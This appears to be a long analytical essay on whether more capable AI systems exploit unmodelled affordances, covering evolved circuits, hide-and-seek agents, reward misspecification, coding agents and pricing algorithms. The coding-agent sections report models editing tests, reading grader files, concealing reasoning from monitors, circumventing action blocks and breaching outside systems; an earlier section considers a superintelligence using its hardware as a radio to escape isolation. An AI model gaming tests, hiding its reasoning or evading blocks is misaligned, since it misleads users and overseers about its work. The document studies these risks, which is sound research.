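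To receive the signals, a circuit needed an aerial and an input that drew almost no current. The printed metal tracks on the board served as the aerial and led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. Bird and Layzell also found that the output voltage of many non-oscillating circuits rose when someone brought a hand close, a further sign of this sensitivity.

Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002) overstates the result in its title. Bird and Layzell describe an aerial and an amplifier, but nothing that decoded or sent a message. The post also quotes Bird's guess that a single mutation probably made the reception possible. That is plausible, because the PCs were already transmitting and the score rewarded amplification.

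Other circuits on the same board relied on different parts of the laboratory. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was plugged in, because current flowed to ground through it. Certain oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, even though the board had high-quality power supplies and extensive filtering that should have isolated it.

### How much did capability contribute?

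These experiments are some of the best evidence for the capability argument. The components were coupled in ways that the usual model of a circuit leaves out, and the search used some outcomes that no one had considered because they scored well. Layzell's circuits were supposed to be oscillators, but the algorithm received only a score, and a circuit could earn one by amplifying a radio signal.

The experiments also weaken the interface argument's fourth premise, that designers can remove couplings until the worst outcome is tolerable. Thompson's chip had one intended input and one intended output, but its behaviour also depended on temperature and on influences between unconnected cells. The soldering iron case shows that even a deliberate attempt to remove a coupling can fail.

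However, the search was far from superhuman. It made random changes and favoured the ones that raised a score. Bird and Layzell compare their radio with a device that is even harder to call intelligent, which the cyberneticist Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Pask put electrodes into a dish of iron sulphate solution, and threads of metal grew between them where the most current flowed. Whenever the device's behaviour improved, he increased the current available for growth. In about half a day, the threads formed an "ear" that could tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone.

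According to Bird and Layzell, a device can develop new sensors like these if it operates in the physical world and its parts have no fixed functions and respond to many kinds of stimulus. None of these conditions requires intelligence. A person or machine also has to reward useful results, and the choice of reward can decide whether the search succeeds. Thompson's earlier attempts failed because Thompson scored only whether the output was above or below the threshold between 0 and 1, so small improvements did not raise the score.

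Capability still contributed something. Guessing 250,000 settings at random would almost certainly not have produced a working discriminator, and Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that the evolved circuit used much less silicon than a human design would need. But the search was crude, and the result came mostly from the couplings and from scoring that was sensitive to them. So keeping a system's capability low doesn't prevent it from finding unmodelled affordances if it learns by trial and error on real hardware.

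The discoveries also did no harm. At worst, the evolved radio was a bad oscillator. The manufacturer had designed Thompson's chip so that no setting of its cells could damage it. The chip's internal connections run in only one direction, so no design can connect two outputs to each other. Thompson could therefore let the search try any design without checking it first.

### Could a superintelligence build a radio inside its computer?

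People sometimes extend these results to a much more capable system, such as the machine in Yudkowsky's example that uses its own circuits as a radio to reach a wireless network. The experiments support one part of that example, since ordinary PCs in Layzell's laboratory, which nobody had intended as transmitters, emitted radio signals strong enough for a crude circuit to pick up.

To send a message this way, a program on an ordinary computer would also have to find a sequence of instructions whose emissions form the right signal. Layzell's algorithm could reconnect its transistors, but a program can't rewire the processor. It can only choose which instructions to run and when. There must also be a receiver that treats the signal as a message. To join a wireless network, the program would have to match the network's frequency and format, and receive the replies.

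The largest difference between Thompson's search and a program in an isolated computer is feedback. Thompson's search received a measurement after every trial, while the program might emit a thousand different signals and never receive any sign that one had reached anything. It would need a sensor, a reply from outside, or some trace inside the machine that revealed what it was emitting. Even with feedback, blind search would face the same obstacle as a Go program learning to spell threats, because half a network connection probably brings no reward.

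A superintelligence might manage without feedback if it knew the hardware well enough to predict the result. This is conceivable, since human engineers design radios from theory, and greater capability would matter a great deal here. But general knowledge of a type of component may not be enough. Layzell's oscillators changed frequency by as much as 30% when he swapped their transistors for nominally identical ones. When he simulated the circuits, including all the stray capacitance he expected, they did not oscillate.

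Later experiments on modern chips found similar differences. Most research of this kind stopped for nearly two decades because the manufacturer discontinued Thompson's type of FPGA and FPGA makers began encrypting their chips' configuration files. This work became possible again after outsiders worked out another chip's file format. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used that chip to evolve a new oscillator, then loaded the design onto three other chips of the same model. It produced no measurable output on two of them and a completely different frequency on the third. Heating the original chip to 62 degrees raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude, until the output dropped to zero.

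Whitley and colleagues also tested a simple oscillator they had designed by hand, which ran at 9.37 to 9.91 MHz on four chips. A deliberate design can therefore carry over between chips much better than an evolved one, which helps the case for a superintelligence that plans its radio in advance. But the frequencies still differed by almost 6%, and a radio usually has to match its channel's frequency far more precisely. The program would probably need detailed knowledge of its particular machine, or a way to correct its errors.

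Other work has confirmed the basic effect. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports repeating Thompson's tone experiment on a modern chip, with over 130 times as many reconfigurations per second as previous approaches. EEJournal's *designless brain like chips created through artificial evolution* describes a network of up to 100 gold nanoparticles that researchers configured by evolution, without knowing exactly how the particles connect. These searches also worked through physical devices, so they make it more credible that a search with feedback can exploit unfamiliar physics, but they don't show that a system can do so without feedback.

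Evolutionary search may not scale to anything as complicated as a network connection, either. *Self-Organising Digital Circuits* (2026) notes that evolutionary search must repeat its full computation for every new circuit, and that even moderately sized designs require substantial resources. A superintelligence would need a different method to succeed, and the evolved circuits provide little evidence about how well that method would work.

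### Simulators and design rules

The simplest way to prevent such discoveries is to score designs in a simulator. A simulated oscillator cannot amplify a PC's radio signals unless a programmer has included the PC, the waves and a board that responds to them. The search can still exploit mistakes in the simulator, but it cannot exploit physics that the simulator omits.

A circuit designed in simulation still has metal tracks that can act as aerials once someone builds it. Simulation no longer prevents the search from exploiting such effects if it later receives measurements from the real device.

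Simulation also rules out useful discoveries. Bird and Layzell argue that it is practically impossible to evolve a truly new sensor in a simulator, because the programmer must decide in advance what each part can detect. Taylor's *Sensor Evolution in Artificial Systems* (2003) describes the same limit in simulated organisms, which cannot evolve ways of interacting with their environment beyond those their designer provided. *Metasensor* (2024) finds that sensor evolution in robotics often still means choosing from a library of parts that the designer selected.

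Designers can instead enforce digital rules on the hardware. Under the usual rules, signals can travel around a feedback loop only at set moments, typically the ticks of a shared clock. This gives every gate time to settle at 0 or 1, so influence from a neighbouring cell disappears unless it is strong enough to flip a bit. The same design then behaves similarly on different chips and across a wide range of temperatures. Thompson's circuit could not have worked under these rules, because it relied on the effects they suppress to keep time.

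Digital rules protect a computer's calculations better than they prevent the computer from affecting its surroundings. The PCs in Layzell's laboratory were digital, yet they emitted the radio signals that his circuits picked up. Keeping those signals from reaching the circuits would have required shielding or more distance from the computers.

Thompson explains that engineers need these rules because nobody could design a circuit on paper while accounting for every electrical interaction between every piece of metal and silicon. But the rules also exclude designs that might be smaller or more efficient. *Explorations in design space* (Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum, 1999) proposes that conventional methods never consider most of the possible circuits, and that evolution can explore some of those. Following the rules would have been only a small disadvantage for the tone task, which is easy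 with a clock, but it would be a greater one for someone who wanted a new kind of sensor.

As a compromise, Thompson planned to test each candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that relied on the peculiarities of one chip would then score badly on the others, but circuits could still use physical effects that all the chips share. Such testing would not reliably have prevented the evolved radio, for example, if every test board had stood near a PC.

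Industry mostly chose simulation, because manufacturers need designs that work on every copy of a chip. *CHIA* (2026), a framework for AI systems that design hardware, also scores designs with simulators, emulators and software that estimates how the finished chip will perform. Whitley and colleagues consider it wasteful to ignore the quirks of individual chips, and they cite a case in which engineers used them. When clock signals on some finished chips were out of step, an evolutionary search synchronized them by adjusting the timing on the chips themselves.

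## Game-playing and coding agents: does exploitation grow with capability?

Simulators allow a more direct test of the capability argument than the circuit experiments did. Researchers can keep the simulated world and the permitted actions the same, make the agent larger or train it longer, and see whether it finds anything new. The argument's fifth premise, that a more capable system searches more of the reachable outcomes, predicts that it will.

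### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among walls, movable boxes and two ramps. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that lead to reward. The hiders scored 1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers' scores were the reverse. Agents could move, grab nearby objects or lock them in place, but received no direct reward for handling objects. At the start of each game, the hiders had time to prepare while the seekers could not move.

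The teams went through six strategies, most of them a response to the other side's last one.

| Strategy | Team | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | Early in training |
| Building a shelter from boxes and locking it | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Climbing into the shelter with a ramp | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Locking the ramps at the edge of the play area | Hiders | About 110 million |
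| "Surfing" to the shelter on top of a box | Seekers | About 380 million |
| Locking every box before building | Hiders | Later still |

Baker and colleagues expected the locked ramps to end the contest. Instead, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box, and ride the box to the shelter. The simulator lets an agent push itself along whether or not it is standing on the ground, so an agent that holds on to the box beneath it can move the box too, which would be impossible in the real world.

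Surfing had been possible since the first game, and the seekers' permitted actions never changed. Surfing was therefore an unmodelled affordance that entered the seekers' effective action space after hundreds of millions of games, while the reachable outcomes stayed the same. The agents also found other flaws. Some hiders fled the play area, shielding themselves with boxes, although the designers had set a 10-point penalty for going too far outside it.

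The strategies that appeared depended on more than the amount of training. Seekers gained little from surfing while they could still use the ramps in the ordinary way, so it became worth learning once the hiders defended against that. Fewer of the six strategies appeared when Baker and colleagues varied the layout less from game to game. The amount of play used for each update of the program also mattered. Runs with the standard 64,000 short stretches of play per update reached the locked-ramp stage in 34 hours, but runs with 16,000 or 8,000 never settled on a successful strategy.

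Baker and colleagues also think that this environment probably holds no more than the six strategies. They had earlier guessed only four, so the new number calls for caution. But the interface argument depends only on the weaker claim that there is a limit, and there is one, because the agents can only move, grab and lock things in a closed simulated space.

### Larger agents in the same simulators

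In hide-and-seek, the opponents improved along with the agent. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, avoided this by training single policies of different sizes on fixed tasks. They used four simulators: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid, in which the player flies a plane along a river. For each, they defined a true objective and one or more proxies, imperfect substitutes that a designer might use because they are easier to measure. They then trained neural networks whose sizes differed by factors of 100 to 10,000 on the proxy and scored them on the true objective.

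For five of the nine proxies, performance on the true objective fell. In four of those five, it fell suddenly at a certain network size, as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call these shifts phase transitions.

The traffic simulator gives the clearest example. The agent controlled some of the cars trying to join a busy highway from a side road. The true objective was a short average journey time, and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge with little disruption to the other cars. Larger ones stopped their own cars on the side road. Average speed rose because the far more numerous cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but the passengers in the stopped cars never reached their destinations. The small networks had the same controls but did not find this strategy.

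The other cases are less clear. In the COVID simulator, the proxy left out political consequences, and larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals showed signs of trouble. This kept both illness and the average level of restrictions low, but Pan and colleagues expected the public to resent the early restrictions. In the diabetes simulator, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the "true" objective was the cost of treatment. Larger networks gave more insulin, which lowered the risk and raised the cost. A patient who could afford the insulin would surely prefer the larger network, so this is an exploit only if we accept that the designers wanted to keep the cost low.

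In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving without shooting and treated the ordinary game score as the true objective. Larger networks flew better and so scored higher on both measures. Some agents also found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game's clock ran on, which let them survive indefinitely without shooting. Pan and colleagues do not link this discovery to network size.

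They also varied training time. For another Riverraid proxy, which put too little weight on smooth flying, more training first raised the true score and then lowered it. Two more experiments varied how precisely a car could set its acceleration and how accurately the COVID agent could observe infections. Pan and colleagues count both as capability, but these experiments changed the interface, because the car could send a wider range of signals and the COVID agent received more information. Finer control of acceleration left the proxy score about the same and lowered the true one, which is evidence that interfaces matter. Only the results on network size and training time bear directly on the capability argument.

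Those results partly support the idea that exploitation grows with capability. With a fixed interface, more capable agents did find strategies that smaller ones had missed. Because the change was sudden, testing a small agent may give no warning about a larger one. Pan and colleagues tried several automatic detectors for the bad strategies, and each did little better than chance on at least one task. However, larger networks caused no such harm for four of the nine proxies. Greater capability led to exploitation only where the agent could reach situations in which the proxy and the true objective diverged.

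### Coding agents and their tests

Today's coding agents are language models that read and edit files, run programs and revise their work. Software usually grades them by running tests on the code they write, which gives them many ways to score well without doing what the user wanted. Researchers call this specification gaming, reward hacking or cheating.

For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took problems from two existing benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions, for example by changing a correct count of 2 to 3. They told the models to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any flaw they found, so a model could pass only by cheating.

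When one expected answer in the tests was wrong, GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks based on repairs to large software projects, but only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems. It passed 54% of the repair tasks when the tests contradicted each other. Some models simply edited the tests, while others used more elaborate workarounds. GPT-5 once created a type of value that counted as equal to any text, so that two incompatible tests both passed. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a function that counted its calls and changed its answer on the second one.

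Models also exploit tasks that they could do honestly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes such behaviour by OpenAI's o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). When METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor, it wrote one that searched the scoring software's memory for the already computed answer and disabled the step that made the timing accurate. METR found exploits in 0.7% of o3's runs on one set of tasks, HCAST, but in every run of one task from another set, RE-Bench.

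Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave thirteen models longer jobs that offered both an honest solution and a shortcut. In one run, o3 had to search a large log file for certain records. It listed the folder's contents, found a file of answers meant for the grader, and copied them. Models took shortcuts much more often in *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Five of the seven models tested took the shortcut in more than half of their runs.

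| Test | Model | Rate of exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, contradictory tests in large projects | GPT-5 | 54% |
| | Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% |
| | o3 | 49% |
| Thaman, jobs with an honest solution | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% |
| *BAITBENCH*, planted shortcuts | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1% |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% |

Models also exploit ordinary benchmarks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a June 2026 study by the software company Cursor. In the study, an AI reviewer examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a standard coding benchmark. It judged that the model had looked up a known solution instead of working one out in 63% of the successful attempts.

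The seekers in hide-and-seek stumbled on surfing over hundreds of millions of games, without any understanding that it broke the rules of physics. A coding agent can read the scoring program and find a weakness within a single run, and it can often predict that the user would object. After o3 had planned the trick with the stored answer, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched what the user wanted, and it answered no every time. Greater capability does matter here, because understanding a program can replace a great deal of trial and error.

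### Do stronger models exploit more often?

Comparisons between models show mixed results. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more, but the newer Claude models, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Rogero reports that Cursor also found that cheating generally rose with capability, except in OpenAI's GPT models. *SpecBench* (2026), a test of long programming projects, found less exploitation by more capable models. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which plants exploits in 21 text-based games, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stood out for using few exploits while winning many games honestly.

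METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. But METR did not think the model was significantly ahead of its rivals at programming or research, so this result is also hard to fit into a simple trend of cheating rising with capability.

Comparing a model with its predecessor removes some of the differences between companies. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four such pairs. Developers had made the second model in each pair by training the first with reinforcement learning on problems that reward step-by-step reasoning. The second model gamed its task more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was larger on coding tasks (301%) than on other tasks (43%), perhaps because the developers had trained these models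 heavily on code. The two DeepSeek models that Thaman tested are a similar pair. They share an architecture and initial training, but the one whose later training consisted of reinforcement learning had an exploit rate of 13.9%, compared with 0.6% for the other.

This is the best evidence that exploitation grows when the interface stays fixed, but it does not show that skill was responsible. Reinforcement learning makes a model better at solving problems, but it also rewards whatever scores well in training, including exploits. Lack of skill clearly limited gaming in some of the original models, which made too little progress on one task to get the chance to game it. To test the effect of skill with less change to habits, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues let the same models reason for longer. All six gamed their tasks somewhat more often at high effort than at low effort, but the difference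 was within the margin of error for three of them, and every model had at least one task where more reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed their tasks most often, or tied for most often, when they did not reason at all.

### Ability and tendency

Part of the confusion comes from a rate that combines two quantities:

rate of successful exploits = share of runs in which the model tries × share of those attempts that succeed

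A model's tendency to cheat and its ability to succeed at it can move in opposite directions. In the Palisade chess experiment, for example, about one in six of o1-preview's attempts to tamper worked. A successor that tried half as often but always succeeded would tamper successfully about three times as often. Zhong and colleagues count only successes, so stronger models get a higher rate even if they are no more inclined to cheat.

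Instructions can change how often a model cheats without changing its ability to cheat. On Zhong and colleagues' short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions, but only 1% of the time when told to stop at a flawed test. The model, tests and permitted actions were the same, so GPT-5 had the skill to cheat in both cases. The strict instructions worked less well on o3, which still cheated 33% of the time, and in the large software projects they reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

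In METR's own trial, instructions hardly helped. METR ran o3 twenty times on one task under each of several wordings. Rogero reprints the figures, which show that o3 used exploits in 80% of runs with the original wording, 80% when asked not to cheat, and 95% when asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. People who did METR's tasks could earn money for high scores, but METR knows of only one who used an exploit of this kind. It adds that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

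Several results suggest that training has lowered this tendency, at least in some settings. Besides the improvement that Zhong and colleagues saw in the Claude models, *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests, reports lower rates for the newer Claude Mythos Preview than for Claude Opus 4.6. On impossible coding problems, Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 cheated 45% of the time. With an instruction not to cheat, the rates were 20% and 37.5%. Mythos Preview is the more capable model, so its lower rate is hard to attribute to a loss of ability.

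But a low exploit rate in one test doesn't reliably predict a low rate in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no exploits in Thaman's main comparison, while the later Opus 4.6 had the highest rate in *BAITBENCH*. Thaman also found that models with rates near zero on the standard tasks exploited harder versions more often. Thaman attributes this to training that suppresses the behaviour only while an honest solution remains manageable. If so, these models keep the ability to exploit tasks after training.

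A falling rate can also mean that models have become better at hiding what they do. METR warned in 2025 that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it would reward exploits that the monitor misses. Rogero cites research in which models trained this way kept exploiting but concealed their reasoning. The rate can also fall because models recognise a test and behave well during it. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. GPT-5.6 Sol may have recognised tests less often, or it may have been less likely to mention them when it did.

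### Why the rates are hard to compare

Stronger models tend to receive longer tasks and more tools, and either may increase cheating even without any gain in skill. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, letting models submit several attempts, with feedback after each failure, raised the average rate of cheating from 33% to 38%. It also raised honest success on the original benchmark from 80% to 83%. Giving models more tools usually increased cheating too. METR found exploits more than 43 times as often in RE-Bench as in HCAST, and one of its explanations is that the RE-Bench tasks let the model read the entire scoring program.

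Testers also search more carefully where they expect to find something. METR first looked for suspiciously high scores in RE-Bench, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where those scores had revealed exploits. Reading every run turned up many more, because most failed attempts to exploit a task had not produced high scores. METR had the impression that o3 exploited tasks more often than earlier models did, but it had not measured the earlier models' overall rate.

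Researchers also disagree about what counts as exploitation. METR counted o3's attempts to read answers that did not exist. Thaman's software flagged any reading of the grader's hidden files. *BAITBENCH* marked a model as cheating for reading the correct answers to the test data only if its final solution depended on them.

Thaman's models exploited harder tasks more, but Zhong and colleagues saw more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks. The two results may be compatible. If an honest solution exists, a harder task makes the shortcut more attractive, but if none exists, an easier task mainly gives the model an easier program to cheat in.

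A model's measured capability can depend on how its cheating is scored. METR summarises a model's skill as a time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours when exploits counted as failures, 71 hours when those runs were discarded, and more than 270 hours when exploits counted as successes. METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. A plot of exploitation against capability could therefore place this model at very different points. If exploits counted as successes, they would raise the model's capability score and so build in the relationship the plot was supposed to test.

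### Exploits inside and outside a sealed environment

The hide-and-seek agents, the stopped cars and the motionless plane all exploited flaws in sealed simulators. The exploits changed a score, and affected the outside world only through what people concluded from it. If a city used the same proxy to control real cars, the same strategy would strand real people on the side road. The agent would not need to be any more capable, because the harm would come from its coupling to real cars.

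Restricting what a coding agent can reach has worked well against known exploits. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the models, cheating dropped almost to zero, but honest performance also fell. Making the tests read-only restored honest performance and blocked one method of cheating, editing the tests. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1 because it relied on that method. Thaman reduced exploits by 88% with simple changes, such as removing the grader's files from the agent's workspace, without reducing honest success.

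A wider interface can also reduce cheating. Zhong and colleagues gave the models one more permitted signal, a way to stop and ask for human help, and GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory tests in large projects fell from 54% to 9%. Cheating fell much less for Claude Opus 4.1, so a designer could not rely on this change to limit it.

Blocking a single route also does not secure an environment. Rogero describes how developers at Qwen, a Chinese AI team, blocked their agents from certain actions on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and the agents tried to get around the block with other commands. Rogero also recounts that in 2026, agents being tested breached the systems of outside organisations.

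## Pricing algorithms that can only set a price

The coding agents could edit tests and search a grader's files because their interfaces allowed it. A pricing algorithm's interface may allow much less. In the simplest case, the algorithm receives past prices and its own profits, and can only set its price for the next round. It can't message a competitor or change the market's software. Yet in several experiments, two such algorithms, each designed to increase only its own seller's profit, settled on prices well above the competitive level.

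Economists call this *algorithmic collusion*. Some use the term for any high prices that learning programs reach without being designed to. Others reserve it for high prices that the programs sustain by punishing a seller who undercuts them. Much of the dispute is about whether the programs do punish undercutting.

### How a few prices become many strategies

Suppose two sellers each choose a high or a low price every round. If a seller remembers only the last round, it can face four situations, because each of the two sellers charged either high or low. A deterministic rule picks one price for each situation, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 rules. Here are five of them:

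| Rule | Both were high | Only the rival was low | Only the rival was high | Both were low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always low | low | low | low | low |
| Always high | high | high | high | high |
| Copy the rival | high | low | high | low |
| High only if both were high | high | low | low | low |
| High if the prices matched | high | low | low | high |

With k prices there are k² situations and k choices in each, so there are k^(k²) possible rules. Three prices give 3^9 = 19,683 rules. Fifteen prices, the number used in the best-known experiment, give 15^225, a number with 265 digits. Many of these rules lead to the same prices against a given rival, so there are fewer distinct outcomes than rules.

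Some of the rules change which price is most profitable for the other seller. In the market that most of these experiments use, each seller earns 0.223 per round if both charge the competitive price and 0.338 if both charge the monopoly price. If only one charges the lower price, it earns 0.368 and the other earns 0.118. Undercutting a rival that always charges the high price is therefore more profitable in every round. But if both sellers follow the last rule in the table and one breaks it once by undercutting, that seller earns 0.368, then 0.223 while both prices are low, and then both return to the high price. It earns 0.591 over those two rounds, less than the 0.675 it would have earned by keeping its price high.

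### Two programs in a simulated market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs would learn such strategies by themselves. Their two sellers offered similar products that cost 1 to make. Customers shifted gradually towards the cheaper product, and some bought neither. Seller 1's sales at prices p₁ and p₂ were:

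q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

The competitive price is about 1.47. At that price, neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing its own price. A monopolist who owned both products would charge about 1.92. The programs chose from fifteen evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97 and remembered only the previous round.

They learned by a method called Q-learning. Each program keeps a table with a row for each of the 225 situations and a column for each of the fifteen prices. Each of the 3,375 cells holds an estimate of the total profit that will follow from charging that price in that situation and choosing the best-rated price from then on. Later profits count for less, by 5% per round. After every round, the program corrects the one cell it has just used:

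new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

In the main case, α, the learning rate, is 0.15, and δ, the weight on the future, is 0.95. Suppose a program undercuts when its estimate for doing so is 6.00. It earns 0.37, but the best estimate in the situation that follows is only 5.60. The new estimate is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.37 + 0.95 × 5.60), or 5.95. The estimate falls, even though the undercut earned a good profit that round, because of the situation it led to. The program can learn this without any concept of a competitor.

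Both programs start by choosing prices at random and do so less and less often. In the main case, about 67% of choices are random after 100,000 rounds, and under 2% after a million. Calvano and colleagues ran each pair until both programs' preferred prices in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds.

They measured the result as a share of the possible gain from collusion:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

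Δ is 0% under competition and 100% under perfect collusion. It averaged between 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration. In the main case it was 85%, and each seller earned about 44% more than under competition. Δ fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Most of the extra profit disappeared when the programs had no memory or gave little weight to future profits, as we would expect if the prospect of rivals responding later were keeping prices up.

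For a more direct test, Calvano and colleagues waited until a pair of programs had settled, forced one to undercut the other for a single round, and then let both return to their learned strategies. The other program cut its price in the next round, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The undercutting seller lost money overall in more than 95% of cases. When the forced cut was small, both programs then cut their prices further. Calvano and colleagues argue that these further cuts make sense as punishment, but not if prices were just drifting back to their old level.

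### Did the programs learn to punish?

Critics argue instead that prices stay high because both programs stop experimenting before they find a profitable way to undercut. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which high prices persist after experimentation ends. In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) studied a version with only two prices, where they could examine every strategy. They found that many of the high prices were not sustained by a strategy of punishing undercutting, and showed that other strategies can produce the same fall and recovery in prices after one program is forced to undercut.

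Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with fifteen prices and 1,024 pairs of programs, then stopped all learning and examined the finished tables. Undercutting for one round lost money in 92% of pairs, much as before. But when they forced one program to raise its price, the other responded by cutting its own in 960 of the pairs. In 914 pairs, all 225 situations eventually led back to the same price or cycle of prices, so prices would have recovered from any disturbance.

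They also calculated the best possible plan against each program's partner. On average, that plan earned 17.5% more than the program's own strategy, and 10.4% more in five pairs trained until they met Calvano and colleagues' criterion for having settled.

The programs' response to price rises is weak evidence by itself, because a punishing strategy may react to any departure from the usual price. Both teams also agree that prices nearly always return. Calvano and colleagues had found that they did so from every possible starting situation in 92% of sessions, and took this as a sign that the programs had learned to restart cooperation. The profitable plans are stronger evidence, because they show that the programs' responses make the simplest undercut unprofitable but don't protect the high price from a seller who plans several rounds ahead.

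Customers pay the same price under either explanation, but the effect of greater capability depends on which one is correct. If prices are high because neither program has found a better plan, a more capable program might find one and bring prices down.

The learning method matters too. Den Boer and colleagues cite work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in which programs ended up at competitive prices when they also worked out, after each round, what they would have earned at the prices they did not charge. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues argued in reply that Asker's team had compared these programs with ones that explored mechanically, and that programs that explore at random do learn genuine collusion. But random exploration can't fully explain high prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point to an experiment by Hansen and colleagues in which programs that could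 not punish anyone also reached high prices.

### Is the learning too slow to matter?

With moderate exploration, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which is eight years at five minutes a round. The 2026 version of *Artificial Collusion* objects that programs learn to collude only over periods too long to matter for the seller's own objective. When each round counts 5% less than the one before, a profit 100 rounds away is worth 0.6% of the same profit today. The paper adds that both sellers must start the same algorithm at the same moment with the same settings, which suggests they would need an explicit agreement first.

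Calvano and colleagues answer that profits begin to rise long before the programs settle, and that sellers could train their programs in simulation. Simulation helps only partly, because the programs learn to coordinate with a particular partner. When the researchers gave each trained program a new partner, Δ fell from 85% to about 20%, then rose almost to its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Other learning methods may be quicker. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms learned collusive pricing much faster in the same kind of market, though only in some runs.

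### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studies a real market, German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they looked for abrupt changes in stations' pricing and found that most occurred around 2017. Stations that choose to adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. To reduce this problem, the researchers used decisions by each brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations.

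Margins rose only at stations that had local competitors, by 9% according to Assad and colleagues' 2020 working paper. Where there were exactly two stations, margins did not change when one adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. Software that only followed costs or demand more closely should also have raised margins at stations with no competitor nearby, so the pattern suggests that the programs affected competition. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* notes that margins rose gradually over a couple of years, about as long as people take to learn to coordinate petrol prices.

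This study can't show what, if anything, the programs had learned. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, an article for non-specialists, also discuss the concern that a software supplier could act as a hub through which its customers collude. Simple differences in speed may also matter. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports Brown and MacKay's finding that all sellers' prices rise when some sellers adopt faster pricing technology than others. The petrol data are good evidence that pricing software can raise margins where sellers compete, but much weaker evidence of learned punishment.

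### Language models as sellers

Language models avoid the long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent received up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The agents could affect each other only through prices. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

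Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. In one, they warned the agent not to undermine profitability, and in the other, they reminded it that a seller with a lower price usually sells more. Prices rose above the competitive level with both versions, and profits came close to monopoly levels with the profitability warning.

To find out why, the researchers returned to early rounds of these runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the agent's next price by an average of 0.039, about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by almost the same amount. The agents' written plans therefore had a small effect on their prices.

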